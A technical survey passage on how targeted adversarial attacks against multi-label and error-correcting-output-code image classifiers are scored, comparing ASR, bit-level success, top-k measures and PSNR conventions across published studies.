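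MLA-LP had a bASR of 42.64% at five flips, which gives a corrected score of −129%. The average image differed from the target in five bits before the attack and 11.5 after it. The bASR doesn't show how many of the five requested flips MLA-LP made, so the average number of other bits it damaged, out of 15, could be anywhere from 6.5 (if it made none of the requested flips) to 11.5 (if it made all five). Tondi and colleagues point out that Zhou and colleagues had tested MLA-LP only on targets that differ from the original in one bit.

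Comparing the corrected score with the ASR also shows whether failed attacks made progress. For a fixed k, the two would be equal if every failed attack left its image unchanged. A corrected score above the ASR means that the failed attacks, on balance, moved the predicted labels closer to the target, and one below it means that they moved them further away.

### Results on VOC2012

For each attack on Tondi and colleagues' Inception-v3 network, the table shows the setting with the highest ASR, or the highest bASR if the ASR was zero at every setting.

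| Requested flips | Baseline | Attack | ASR | bASR | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2.1 | 89.5% | JMA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | ML-C&W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | | LOTS | 66% | 97.9% | 80% |
| | | MLA-LP | 58% | 95.6% | 58% |
| | | SemA-ML | 12% | 87.4% | −20% |
| 5 | 75% | JMA | 95% | 99.4% | 98% |
| | | ML-C&W | 90% | 98.8% | 95% |
| | | MLA-LP | 0% | 42.6% | −129% |
| | | SemA-ML | 0% | 74.1% | −4% |
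| 10 | 50% | JMA | 88% | 98.1% | 96% |
| | | ML-C&W | 72% | 95.6% | 91% |
| | | MLA-LP | 0% | 51.7% | 3% |
| | | SemA-ML | 0% | 49.9% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | JMA | 26% | 68.0% | 68% |
| | | ML-C&W | 0% | 8.8% | 9% |

With targets from the training set, SemA-ML reached the target on 12% of the images. Its bASR of 87.4% was below the baseline, meaning that the attack left the average image further from its target than before.

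At ten flips, JMA leads ML-C&W by 16 points in ASR and by less than three in bASR. The attacks leave about the same number of wrong bits on a failed image, but ML-C&W fails more than twice as often. The distortion figures for these tests cover different sets of images, so they do not show which attack needs the smaller change.

The 20-flip test shows that bASR can reveal improvements that ASR misses when ASR is close to zero. As Tondi and colleagues raised JMA's iteration limit from 200 to 500, 1,000 and 2,000, its bASR rose from 18% to 33%, 51% and 68%. Its ASR was 0% at both 200 and 500 iterations, then rose to 3% at 1,000 and 26% at 2,000.

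For the final result, Tondi and colleagues report that the JMA attack modifies almost 70% of the labels. This figure is an average and may be typical of few images. JMA flipped all 20 labels on 26% of the images and an average of about 11 on the rest.

When Song and colleagues introduced ML-C&W, they also tried to flip all 20 labels on VOC2012, using an Inception-v3 network. About 95% of the bits ended up as the attacker wanted, compared with at most 9% in the later tests. On the older VOC 2007 dataset, only 45% did.

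Several differences could explain the gap. Song and colleagues trained their network with a different loss function and started the search with a penalty weight of 100,000, while Tondi and colleagues started at 0.01 or 0.5. It may also matter which image is scored after a failure. Song and colleagues keep the perturbation that satisfies the most conditions, which favours a high bASR. A program that returns the last image or the original one can have the same ASR but a much lower bASR.

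In the ML-C&W results at ten flips, one setting has an ASR of 41.86%, which is impossible with 200 images, although 72 successes out of 172 would give it. In the same results, two other networks, one based on CLIP and one a vision transformer, have identical values in every column except running time. This looks like a copying error, so these values are not evidence about either network.

### More labels, higher baselines

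MS-COCO has 80 labels and NUS-WIDE has 81, so a target that flips ten of them leaves most bits unchanged, and the baseline rises to about 87.5%. The number of wrong bits per image is easier to interpret here than bASR. An unchanged image would have ten wrong bits, or slightly more if the network had made mistakes.

| Dataset and network | Attack | ASR | bASR | Wrong bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
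| MS-COCO, Swin-B | JMA | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | ML-C&W | 0% | 75.8–79.8% | 16.1–19.4 |
| | MLA-LP | 0% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| | SemA-ML | 0% | 85.2% | 11.9 |
| MS-COCO, CLIP | JMA | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | ML-C&W | 11–21% | 93.3–94.8% | 4.2–5.4 |
| | MLA-LP | 0% | 88.2% | 9.5 |
| | SemA-ML | 0% | 86.0% | 11.2 |
| NUS-WIDE, CLIP | JMA | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| | ML-C&W | 0% | 70.7–76.1% | 19.3–23.7 |
| | MLA-LP | 0% | 88.4% | 9.4 |
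| | SemA-ML | 0% | 86.3% | 11.1 |

JMA's figures are for its two better settings. With the smallest step size, its ASR on MS-COCO was still 100% against Swin-B, a transformer network, but only 46% against the CLIP-based network.

The baseline is approximate because Tondi and colleagues describe the target as a changed version of the true labels, and a network may get some of the 80 or 81 labels wrong before the attack. If the network gets m labels wrong at random on a typical image, its output for the unchanged image differs from the target in about 10 + 0.75m bits. If m is about 2, SemA-ML's results would fit an attack that leaves images unchanged.

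No such allowance can explain the ML-C&W results on Swin-B. The attack's best setting left 16 wrong bits, which would require the classifier to make about eight mistakes per image before the attack. ML-C&W almost certainly made the labels worse, even though a bASR of 76–80% looks like partial success.

MLA-LP and SemA-ML have a higher bASR on MS-COCO than on VOC2012, and Tondi and colleagues write that they therefore "work better" on MS-COCO. Nearly all of the increase comes from the baseline, which for ten flips is 50% on VOC2012 and 87.5% on MS-COCO. MLA-LP left 9.7 wrong bits per image on VOC2012 and 8.9 or 9.5 on MS-COCO. SemA-ML left more wrong bits on MS-COCO (more than 11) than on VOC2012 (10.0).

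The same problem affects the separate test of SemA-ML on NUS-WIDE, where the targets suit its assumptions. With targets from the training set, which differed from the original by an average of 4.37 bits, SemA-ML had an ASR of 20% and a bASR of 95.7%. The baseline is 94.6%, so the corrected score is 20%, the same as the ASR, although Tondi and colleagues comment that SemA-ML can now attack most of the labels. These scores are what one would expect if SemA-ML succeeded completely on a fifth of the images and left the rest unchanged.

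When the goal was to switch every label off, SemA-ML's ASR rose to 48%. This goal required only 2.9 flips on average, so the baseline was already 96.4%, close to SemA-ML's bASR of 97.1%. The failed images had about 4.5 wrong bits each. SemA-ML may have succeeded on images with one or two labels and failed on those with more.

### Counting requested and other bits separately

Multi-label research often reports the Hamming loss, which is the share of bits that are wrong. Over all bits it equals 1 − bASR, so it has the same baseline problem. Song and colleagues avoid this by calculating it separately for the labels the attacker wants to change (set A) and those the attacker wants to keep (set B). If every label belongs to one of the sets, the overall figure follows from the two parts:

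1 − bASR = [k · H_A + (n − k) · H_B] / n

H_A is the share of requested changes that the attack missed, and H_B is the share of other bits that it changed. H_A and H_B cannot be calculated from bASR alone, because many pairs of values give the same bASR.

In one test, Song and colleagues picked 1,000 VOC 2007 images on which the network had every label right. For each image, they tried to remove one label and add another while keeping the other 18. The table includes a multi-label version of the fast gradient sign method and Song and colleagues' own attacks, Rank I and Rank II, which try to put the labels' scores in a chosen order. The bit agreement follows from the formula above, and the baseline is exactly 90%.

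| Attack | Requested changes missed | Other bits damaged | Bit agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 90.5% | 0.6% | 90.4% | 0.14 |
| Rank I | 19.0% | 4.2% | 94.3% | 0.66 |
| ML-C&W | 5.0% | 0.4% | 99.1% | 0.93 |
| Rank II | 0.0% | 0.6% | 99.5% | 0.97 |

The fast gradient sign method has a bit agreement above 90% even though it missed nine out of ten requested changes. Rank I missed 19% of the requested changes and damaged 4.2% of the other bits. Because each image has two requested changes and 18 other bits, Rank I missed an average of 0.38 requested changes and damaged 0.75 other bits per image.

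Reporting missed changes and damage to other bits separately also shows trade-offs that a single score hides. On VOC2012, ML-C&W missed 1.65% of the requested changes and damaged 0.08% of the other bits, while Rank II missed 0.90% and damaged 0.20%. Their overall bit agreement is almost the same, at 99.8% and 99.7%. Rank II is the better choice for an attacker who cares most about the requested changes, and ML-C&W for one who mainly wants to avoid changing other bits.

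The F1 score in the last column deals with a related problem, which is that most labels are absent from most images. For one image, it is twice the number of labels that appear in both the output and the target, divided by the number in the output plus the number in the target. Correctly absent labels do not count. VOC2012 photographs have 1.43 labels on average, so an attack that switched every label off would match about 93% of the bits of a typical target from the dataset. That is more than an unchanged image matches, even though the attack ignores the target, but its F1 score would be zero. F1 is unsuitable when the target has no labels, because even a perfect result gives zero divided by zero.

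None of these averages shows how often an attack made all the requested changes to the same image. Measuring this requires another all-or-nothing rate, the share of images in which every bit in A changed, regardless of B. For instance, if an attacker needs to hide two objects together, an H_A of 50% is useless if one of them remains visible in every image.

### Success in the top k labels

Some systems always return the k labels with the highest scores, however high or low those scores are. (Here k is the length of the list, not the number of requested flips.) *TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks on such systems. Its targeted attack aims to make the system return, in any order, k labels that the attacker has chosen, none of which is a true label of the image.

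Hu and colleagues' printed formula for the success rate compares the returned labels with the image's true labels, which is a test for an untargeted attack. If it were applied literally to a targeted attack with k at least as large as the number of true labels, it would count a success as soon as one true label left the returned list. Their targeted results presumably use the chosen set of labels instead, since that is their stated goal.

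Success at one list length is a poor predictor of success at another. Hu and colleagues' untargeted attack, designed to push all true labels out of the top three, succeeded on 99.6% of VOC2012 images. The same attack's success rate fell to 3.6% when the system returned five labels and 0.3% when it returned ten, because the true labels had moved just below third place.

A correct ranking also doesn't guarantee that labels cross a threshold. Song and colleagues used Rank I to try to remove "person" from 100 VOC 2007 images that had at least one other label. Afterwards, only 0.2% of the label pairs they checked were in the wrong order. But "person" was still above the 0.5 threshold in 98 images, because Rank I only requires it to score below the labels that were meant to stay.

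Exact top-k success is as strict as ASR. Su, Wu and Zhu argue in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* that such yes-or-no measures cannot distinguish good partial results from bad ones. In one of their examples, an image has three true labels and the attacker wants all of them out of the top three. One attack leaves two of the labels in the top three and another leaves only one, but the existing measure gives both attacks the same score.

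They propose two alternatives. For targeted attacks, the soft ASR is the average share of the chosen labels that appear in the top k. The label flip rate is the share of true labels whose scores fall below 0.5. The table shows their results on VOC2012 for k = 10, with the ten lowest-scoring labels as the target:

| Attack | Exact top-10 success | Soft ASR | Label flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-C&W | 5.3% | 37.6% | 77.4% |
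| Rank I | 14.7% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Hu and colleagues' attack | 36.4% | 76.8% | 94.0% |
| Su and colleagues' attack | 37.5% | 78.3% | 98.2% |

ML-C&W's success rate is 5%, 38% or 77%, depending on the measure. The label flip rate does not depend on the chosen labels, so it is a poor measure of targeted success. For example, Rank I switched off nearly all the true labels but, on average, put only four of the ten chosen labels in the top ten.

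Soft ASR has an unchanged-image baseline too. In the table it is zero, because the targets are the ten lowest-scoring labels, and none of these can start in the top ten. The baseline is much higher when the attacker chooses the ten highest-scoring labels that are not true. Before the attack, the top ten labels of a correctly ranked image are its true labels and the highest-scoring of the others. If the images have 1.43 true labels on average, like the dataset as a whole, about 86% of the chosen labels are already there. In this easy test, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method had an exact success rate of 2.7% and a soft ASR of 80.1%, which is probably lower than the soft ASR of the unchanged images.

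Exact success rates for the same attack also vary between papers. In the hard test with k = 10, Hu and colleagues report 57.0% for their own attack, while Su and colleagues measured 36.4% for it. Both groups used VOC2012 and an Inception-v3 network, but the networks were trained separately and the computing budgets may have differed.

An attack designed for partial success can also behave differently from one designed for complete success. Su and colleagues show an image with the labels "person", "motorbike" and "boat", where the attacker wants to remove all three. With equal weight on each label, the attack removed only "boat". Reducing the weight on "person", the hardest label to remove, allowed the attack to remove both "boat" and "motorbike", but made complete success less likely.

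### Which measure fits which attacker

Full-label ASR suits an attacker who needs an exact combination of labels. Tondi and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants the classifier to label a daytime photograph of a car in the rain as a car at night in dry weather. If another program acts on the combination, two correct changes out of three may be useless. Even making all the requested changes may be useless if the classifier no longer detects the car.

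For the spammer described by Song and colleagues, the useful figures are how often the attack gets the image classified as harmless and how often it wrongly changes the scenery label. Both figures should leave out labels the spammer does not care about. Including them would penalise changes that do not harm the attack, and ASR would count an image with any such change as a failure.

Partial success matters most when each label has value by itself. Song and colleagues mention that a system's operators could defend its users by altering images so that other people's classifiers cannot infer the users' sensitive attributes. Hiding four attributes out of five protects users better than hiding none, so the share of requested changes that succeed is a sensible main measure. Damage to other labels still matters if the system needs them. Top-k success is the natural choice for search engines and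 image-tagging services that show a short list, provided that k matches the list's length.

Bit-level agreement adds very little when an attack tries to hide a single object. In *MLA-CoE*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) attack classifiers that reveal only their final labels, without scores or gradients. They take images with at least two labels, pick one label at random and try to remove it while keeping the other 19 bits unchanged. An attack succeeds only if it matches the full target vector and keeps the perturbation under a fixed size limit. On 100 images from each of two VOC datasets and with two networks, their attack succeeded on 66–91% of the images, and the weaker of two earlier attacks succeeded on 14–35%.

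Chen and colleagues report no bit-level score, and one would be of little use for their method. The method blurs the object until the classifier's answer matches the target, then shrinks the perturbation and rejects any step that breaks the match. It therefore usually fails because it finds no starting image or because the perturbation stays too large, not because some of the bits are wrong. Even if an attack returned the original image after each failure, bit-level scores would fall in a narrow range when the target changes only one of 20 bits. An ASR of 14% would become a bASR of 95.7%, and an ASR of 91% would become 99.6%.

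## Reaching a target class with some code bits wrong

On a multi-label classifier, a single wrong bit makes a targeted attack fail, so ASR can never exceed bit-level success (bASR). With error-correcting output codes (ECOC), ASR can exceed bASR because the code tolerates errors, so the classifier can predict the target class while several bits are still wrong. An attack can have an ASR of 100% and a bASR of only about 80%.

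### The decoding rule

Let f(x) be the network's n outputs, each between −1 and 1, and let cₖ be the codeword of class k. In the scheme of Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, the classifier gives class k the probability

pₖ(x) = max(f(x)·cₖ, 0) / Σᵢ max(f(x)·cᵢ, 0)

The products f(x)·cₖ are the correlations described earlier. The classifier sets negative correlations to zero and divides the rest by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1. If at least one correlation is positive, the class with the largest correlation gets the highest probability.

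The largest correlation also belongs to the nearest codeword, as *HiER-BLS* (2026), which applies such codes to another type of network, points out. This follows from

‖f(x) − cₖ‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + n − 2·f(x)·cₖ

since only the last term depends on the class. An attacker therefore has to bring the outputs closer to the target's codeword than to any other.

### Five flips out of eight

The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks in the published tests use a 16-bit Hadamard code, in which any two codewords differ in exactly 8 bits. No 16-bit code for ten classes can guarantee a larger distance. Verma and Swami cite Plotkin's bound, which limits the minimum distance of an n-bit code for M classes to (n/2)·M/(M − 1), rounded down. For n = 16 and M = 10, the limit is 8.

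Suppose every output is exactly +1 or −1 and the outputs for the unaltered image equal the original class's codeword. Their correlation is then 16 with that codeword and 0 with every other. Flipping one of the eight bits where the original and target codewords differ lowers the original's correlation by 2 and raises the target's by 2. It may also raise a third class's correlation, because every other codeword agrees with the target in four of these eight bits and with the original in the other four.

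| Differing bits flipped | Original | Target | Highest possible for a third class | Bits matching the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 8 of 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 11 of 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 of 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 13 of 16 |
| 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 of 16 |

At four flips, the original and the target tie, and a third class may tie with them. At five, the target wins with 13 of 16 bits matching, or 81%. Flipping the last three bits would raise the classifier's confidence but not change its prediction. The 32-bit code used for traffic signs works the same way. Its codewords differ in 16 bits, so nine flips are enough and leave seven bits wrong.

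Flipping a bit that the original and target codes share doesn't help the attacker, because it lowers the correlation with each by 2. It can also leave a third class with the highest correlation.

### Graded outputs

Real outputs lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the decoding rule gives more weight to those closer to either end. In the two cases below, the eight bits shared by the original and the target have the correct sign and a magnitude of 0.9, so the other eight bits determine the outcome.

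| The eight differing bits | Bits on the target's side | Original | Target | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three flipped (strength 0.9), five not (0.2) | 11 of 16 | 5.5 | 8.9 | target |
| Five flipped (0.2), three not (0.9) | 13 of 16 | 8.9 | 5.5 | original |

The attack with fewer flipped bits succeeds and the one with more fails, so the number of flipped bits after thresholding doesn't determine which class wins. The original ECOC method from the 1990s would reverse these outcomes, because it thresholds each output and then picks the codeword with the fewest differing bits. Philippon and Gagné (2023) chose the graded rule for their tests in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* because thresholding removes the gradient that a white-box attack would follow.

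They also counted how many bits untargeted attacks changed in CIFAR-10 networks that used a 16-bit code with a minimum distance of 8. When groups of four bits shared most of their network layers, the most common number of wrong bits was 8, as expected if attacks often moved the output all the way to another codeword. When each bit had a separate network, the counts were more spread out, with a small peak near four, the fewest errors that can defeat the code. Bit-level success against ECOC therefore depends partly on how the network is built, even among successful attacks.

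A bit-level score for ECOC also has to use the outputs before decoding. If it used the predicted class's codeword instead, every success would score 100% and every failure 50%, so the average would just be the ASR on another scale.

### One-hot labels

The same thing happens with one-hot encoding. The label vectors of two classes differ in two bits, so an attack that ends on any class other than the target has exactly two bits wrong. With n classes,

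bASR = 1 − (2/n)·(1 − ASR)

For 1,000 classes, an unchanged image already has a bASR of 99.8%, and an ASR of 50% becomes a bASR of 99.9%. Such small differences are hard to see in a table, and the bASR adds no information beyond the ASR.

### A defence based on distance

Verma and Swami used codewords that lie further apart because of this small distance between one-hot labels. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. If J is about as large for both encodings, moving the logits between the more distant codewords takes a larger perturbation.

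Verma and Swami recognised that this argument weakens if the errors in different bits are correlated, because one perturbation can then flip many bits together, which reduces the effective distance between codewords. They therefore split the code among several networks with no shared parameters, each producing a few bits.

On CIFAR-10, their 16-bit ensemble classified 76% of images correctly under an untargeted Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, compared with 8% for an ordinary softmax network. Attack success therefore fell from 92% to 24%. Both of these rates probably include images that the networks misclassified without any attack. If so, the attack changed the answer on only about 14% of the images that the ensemble had classified correctly.

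In an early version of their study, *On the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error correcting output codes*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2020) gave different numbers, crediting the defence with a fall from 100% to 29%. Verma and Swami's published results table has neither figure, but both accounts give a drop of about 70 points.

### Attacks that take the code into account

The drop did not hold under an attack designed for the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including this one, and broke them all. They were suspicious of this defence because its reported accuracy was nearly 40% even when the attacker could change every pixel by half the full range. That limit lets an attacker turn any image into a uniform grey square, so the original attack must have missed solutions that existed.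 Verma and Swami had read the same accuracy curve as evidence of genuine robustness because accuracy fell steeply as the limit grew.

Tramèr and colleagues traced the cause to the code, which passed the outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax before the attack's loss took another logarithm. This chain is numerically unstable and spoils the gradients. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and used a loss based on the gap between classes. With pixel changes limited to 0.031 (about 8 of 255 levels), accuracy fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted an attempt as successful if it worked at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%, compared with the 57% that Verma and Swami had reported for the same limit.

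The attack was still untargeted, since any of the nine classes counted as a success. Zhang and colleagues also tested the harder task of reaching one randomly chosen class, though without a limit on distortion. At the most generous setting, the ECOC attack succeeded 98.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 93.3% on the traffic signs, compared with 92.6% and 42.3% for the adapted C&W attack. The ECOC attack's average PSNR was 38.4 dB on CIFAR-10 and 39.0 dB on the traffic signs, a typical change of about 3 levels out of 255 per pixel value.

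The other attack on traffic signs shows that the code protects at most 7% of the images from a targeted attack of unlimited size, although the C&W result alone might suggest that it protects more than half. A low ASR can mean either that the classifier is hard to attack or that the attack is poorly suited to it, and we can't tell which from the ASR alone. The highest ASR that any attack achieves is a lower bound on the classifier's vulnerability.

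### Why Carlini–Wagner does badly

Zhang and colleagues blame the adapted C&W attack's use of the correlations, which are computed after the tanh function squeezes the logits into the range −1 to 1. The slope of tanh is 1 at a logit of 0, about 0.01 at 3 and about 0.0002 at 5, so when the network is confident about a bit, a small change in the image barely changes the correlations. The ECOC attack uses the logits directly instead.

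The results on the three datasets fit this explanation. C&W succeeded most often on CIFAR-10, where the network makes the most mistakes on clean images, and least often on the traffic signs, where it makes the fewest. More accurate networks tend to have larger logits, where tanh is flatter. But three datasets are weak evidence. The traffic-sign code is also twice as long, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider gap there to this extra length.

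The ECOC attack is more successful than the adapted C&W attack, although its objective is stricter. Its penalty is lowest only when every bit is on the target's side, whereas the adapted C&W attack requires only that the target's correlation be the largest. The ECOC algorithm still accepts any image that the classifier assigns to the target class.

The later tests by Tondi and colleagues also show that an attack's goal matters less than how it searches. On traffic signs, JMA and C&W both aim for the largest correlation, and they succeeded on up to 99% and 31% of images, respectively. The ECOC attack and ML-C&W both try to get every bit right, and they succeeded on 93% and 78%, respectively. MLA-LP, which treats every combination of bits as a valid answer, never succeeded. JMA was also far faster than the ECOC attack.

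An attack designed for the code can do worse than other attacks. In the same tests on MNIST, LOTS reached 78% and JMA 100%, compared with 73% for the ECOC attack.

### Comparing the code with one-hot labels

Measuring how much protection the code adds requires a comparison with an ordinary network under an attack that suits that network. The early version of Zhang and colleagues' study makes this comparison for traffic signs, with 100 images per test. In each row, all attacks have the same budget, defined as the number of penalty weights tried and the maximum number of updates for each weight.

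| Budget (weights × updates) | Starting weight | ECOC network, ECOC attack | ECOC network, C&W | One-hot network, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.0001 | 33% | 7% | 32% |
| 5 × 200 | 0.0001 | 40% | 11% | 41% |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0001 | 52% | 15% | 54% |
| 5 × 500 | 0.01 | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| 10 × 2,000 | 0.1 | 98% | 43% | 86% |

Under C&W alone, the ECOC network looks two to five times as hard to attack as the one-hot network. With an attack suited to each network, the difference disappears, and at the largest budget the ECOC network is easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, however, the code slowed the attacker down. At the smallest budget, the ECOC attack succeeded on 69% of images, while C&W succeeded on 90% against the one-hot network. At the largest budget, the rates were 99% and 100%, but the attacker still needed 1 to 2 dB of extra distortion against the ECOC network, which Zhang and colleagues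 call a minor gain in security.

This research group's C&W figures for CIFAR-10 differ between versions. With five weights and up to 500 updates, the early version gives 41% and the later one 62.3%. With 100 and 300 images, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the networks or the code had probably changed.

The network that Zhang and colleagues attacked also differs from the one that Verma and Swami described. All the branches in Zhang and colleagues' network share their first six layers, which could make it easier to flip many bits together. But Tramèr and colleagues worked with Verma and Swami's own code, and their attack succeeded against that network too.

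### Later ECOC networks

Philippon and Gagné tested how much sharing layers matters. They trained 16-bit CIFAR-10 networks in which each feature extractor served four bits, two bits or one, and attacked 2,000 images with pixel changes of up to 0.031. Against one of their strongest attacks, accuracy was 1.4% with four bits per extractor, 7.1% with two and 26.4% with one (fully separate networks). Ordinary networks and ensembles had almost zero accuracy against at least one attack of this kind.

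This is the best evidence that an output code can provide some real robustness. Philippon and Gagné removed the operations that spoil gradients and confirmed that accuracy fell to about zero when they raised the perturbation limit to 0.08. They also kept the last successful image instead of the final one, and this change alone reduced accuracy from 41.1% to 26.4%. They do not list attacks with nine separate targets and repeated random starts, which Tramèr and colleagues had used to reduce accuracy from below 20% to below 5%, so the true accuracy may be lower.

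Accuracy against the strongest attacks with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length fell as the codes got longer, from 27.0% with 16 bits to 20.9% with 32 and 16.3% with 64. Philippon and Gagné suspect that the longer codes gave the separate networks tasks that were too similar. Training each network on images altered to fool it raised accuracy under attack to 41.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 85.8% to 80.7%.

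*Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019) trains all the bits together and reports up to 17.4 points more accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 than Verma and Swami's method. This gain is harder to judge because the comparison uses well-known general attacks, the kind that had made the earlier defence look stronger than it was.

*Contrastive ECOC* (Chou and Chen, 2025) lets the network learn its own codewords. Against projected gradient descent, its three versions kept 2.4–14.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 0% for a standard network. On traffic signs, the most robust version kept 13.0%, but its accuracy on clean images was only 57.9%, compared with 92% for the standard network. Chou and Chen do not state the size of the perturbations, and they ran no attack designed for their codes.

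A classifier can also use the code to look for bits that an attack leaves wrong. Tramèr and colleagues suggest, as an exercise for readers, a classifier that rejects any image whose bits do not exactly match a codeword. The attack with 13 of 16 matching bits would then fail, and the attacker would have to get every bit right, as in the multi-label case. The classifier would also reject some clean images.

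*Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* (Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues, 2026) develops a graded version of this idea for networks that label every pixel or find objects in a scene. Fully consistent output bits would equal an average of the codewords, weighted by the class probabilities. The decoder finds the probabilities that fit best and uses the remaining error to flag altered images. In the 16-bit example, five clean flips leave such an error because the output also correlates with the codewords of unrelated classes. Flipping all eight bits leaves no error, so an attacker who knows about the detector could aim to do that. Zhang and colleagues had already come close on CIFAR-10, since the average target probability of 0.993 at their largest confidence margin leaves very little positive correlation with any other class.

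## Computing, converting and averaging PSNR

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends only on the original and attacked images, unlike success rates, which depend on the classifier's answer. Anyone who has both images can recalculate the PSNR, but the result can vary by several decibels with choices that papers often leave out, such as which pixel values count and how to average over images.

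### From pixel changes to decibels

Suppose an attack changes the four pixels of a tiny grey image by 0, 2, −4 and 2 levels, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Calculating the PSNR takes four steps:

1. Square each change, which gives 0, 4, 16 and 4.
2. Average the squares. The mean squared error (MSE) is 24/4 = 6.
3. Divide the square of the largest possible pixel value by the MSE: 255²/6 = 10,837.5.
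4. Take the base-10 logarithm and multiply it by 10, which gives 40.3 dB.

For an image with N pixel values and a largest possible value L, the formulas are

MSE = (1/N) · Σᵢ δᵢ²

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L²/MSE)

The sum of the squared changes is also the squared length of the perturbation, so for L = 255 the PSNR equals

20 log₁₀(255·√N / ‖δ‖₂)

Zhang and colleagues write it this way. In the example, ‖δ‖₂ is √24 = 4.90, and the result is again 40.3 dB.

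The "signal" in PSNR is the constant L², which does not depend on the image, so the same perturbation has the same PSNR on a dark photograph as on a bright one.

A drop of 10 dB means the MSE is ten times as large. A drop of 3 dB means the MSE has about doubled, and a drop of 6 dB means the typical pixel change has doubled. An unchanged image has an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR. The lowest possible PSNR is 0 dB, which occurs only when every pixel value changes from black to white or from white to black.

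It often helps to convert a PSNR back into levels. The root mean square change, a measure of the typical change per pixel value, is 255 · 10^(−PSNR/20), which gives 0.8 levels at 50 dB, 2.6 at 40 dB, 8.1 at 30 dB and 25.5 at 20 dB.

### Converting limits on the perturbation

Many papers limit how far any single pixel value may move and do not report PSNR. If the limit is ε levels, the MSE cannot exceed ε², so the PSNR cannot fall below 20 log₁₀(255/ε).

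| Largest change allowed | On a scale from 0 to 1 | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 0.004 | 48.1 dB |
| 4 levels | 0.016 | 36.1 dB |
| 8 levels | 0.031 | 30.1 dB |
| 16 levels | 0.063 | 24.0 dB |

An attack reaches these values only if it changes every pixel value by the full amount, so two attacks with the same limit can have very different PSNRs. The fast gradient sign method comes close, because it moves nearly all values by the same step. An attack that moves a quarter of the values by 8 levels and leaves the rest unchanged has an MSE of 16 and a PSNR of 36.1 dB, the same as one that moves every value by 4 levels.

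The Euclidean length of a perturbation, ‖δ‖₂, determines its PSNR exactly. For an image with N values between 0 and 1, the PSNR is 20 log₁₀(√N/‖δ‖₂) dB. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a length of 0.5 corresponds to 40.9 dB. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a length of 3 corresponds to 42.2 dB. The second perturbation is six times as long but has a higher PSNR because it is spread over 49 times as many values. On the larger image, a length of 0.5 would give 57.8 dB.

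The conversion also puts results reported as lengths on the same scale. On a 28 × 28 grey image, the size used in MNIST, perturbations with lengths of 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 would have PSNRs of 23.2, 18.1 and 13.3 dB. A PSNR of 13.3 dB corresponds to a typical change of 55 levels per pixel.

Neither the length of the perturbation nor the PSNR determines the largest change to any single value. A length of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image could come from changing every value by 2.3 levels or one value by 127.5 levels.

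### Which values count, and on what scale

A colour image has three values per pixel, so N should be H × W × 3, where H and W are the height and width in pixels. *Fast Cosine Transform to increase speed-up and efficiency of Karhunen-Loeve Transform* (2016), a paper on image compression, divides the squared changes by the image size and by three. *Image Thresholding* (2026) says the usual method is to average the MSEs of the three channels, which gives the same result. Dividing by H × W alone, which is correct for grey images, makes the MSE of a colour image three times as large and lowers the PSNR by 10 log₁₀ 3 = 4.77 dB.

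*Quality assessment of the MPEG-4 scalable video CODEC* (2009) notes that video engineers commonly measure PSNR only on luminance, a weighted sum of red, green and blue that represents brightness. *Explore Cross-Codec Quality-Rate Convex Hulls Relation for Adaptive Streaming* (2024) combines the PSNRs of luminance and two colour channels, giving luminance four times the weight of each colour channel.

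These choices matter a great deal if an attack changes some colours more than others. For example, if it raises the blue value of every pixel by 8 levels and leaves red and green unchanged, luminance changes by only 0.9 levels under the standard weights (0.299 for red, 0.587 for green and 0.114 for blue).

| Convention | PSNR |
|---|---|
| Squared changes divided by H × W × 3 | 34.8 dB |
| Squared changes divided by H × W | 30.1 dB |
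| Luminance only | 48.9 dB |
| Luminance and two colour channels, weighted 4:1:1 | 47.3 dB |
| Average of the PSNRs for red, green and blue | infinite |

The peak value L also has to match the scale of the pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, L is 1, and using 255 by mistake adds 48.1 dB. Some networks take inputs from −1 to 1, so L is 2, and using 1 lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. Other networks divide each channel by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.225, a PSNR calculated from the network's inputs with L = 1 is 13 dB too low, so the perturbation has to be converted back to the original pixel scale first. *Fast Cosine Transform to increase speed-up and efficiency of Karhunen-Loeve Transform* gives the peak of an 8-bit image as 256 instead of 255, which adds only 0.03 dB.

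### Averaging over many images

The PSNR and MSE of a single image can each be computed from the other, but the average PSNR of a set of images cannot be computed from their average MSE, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms.

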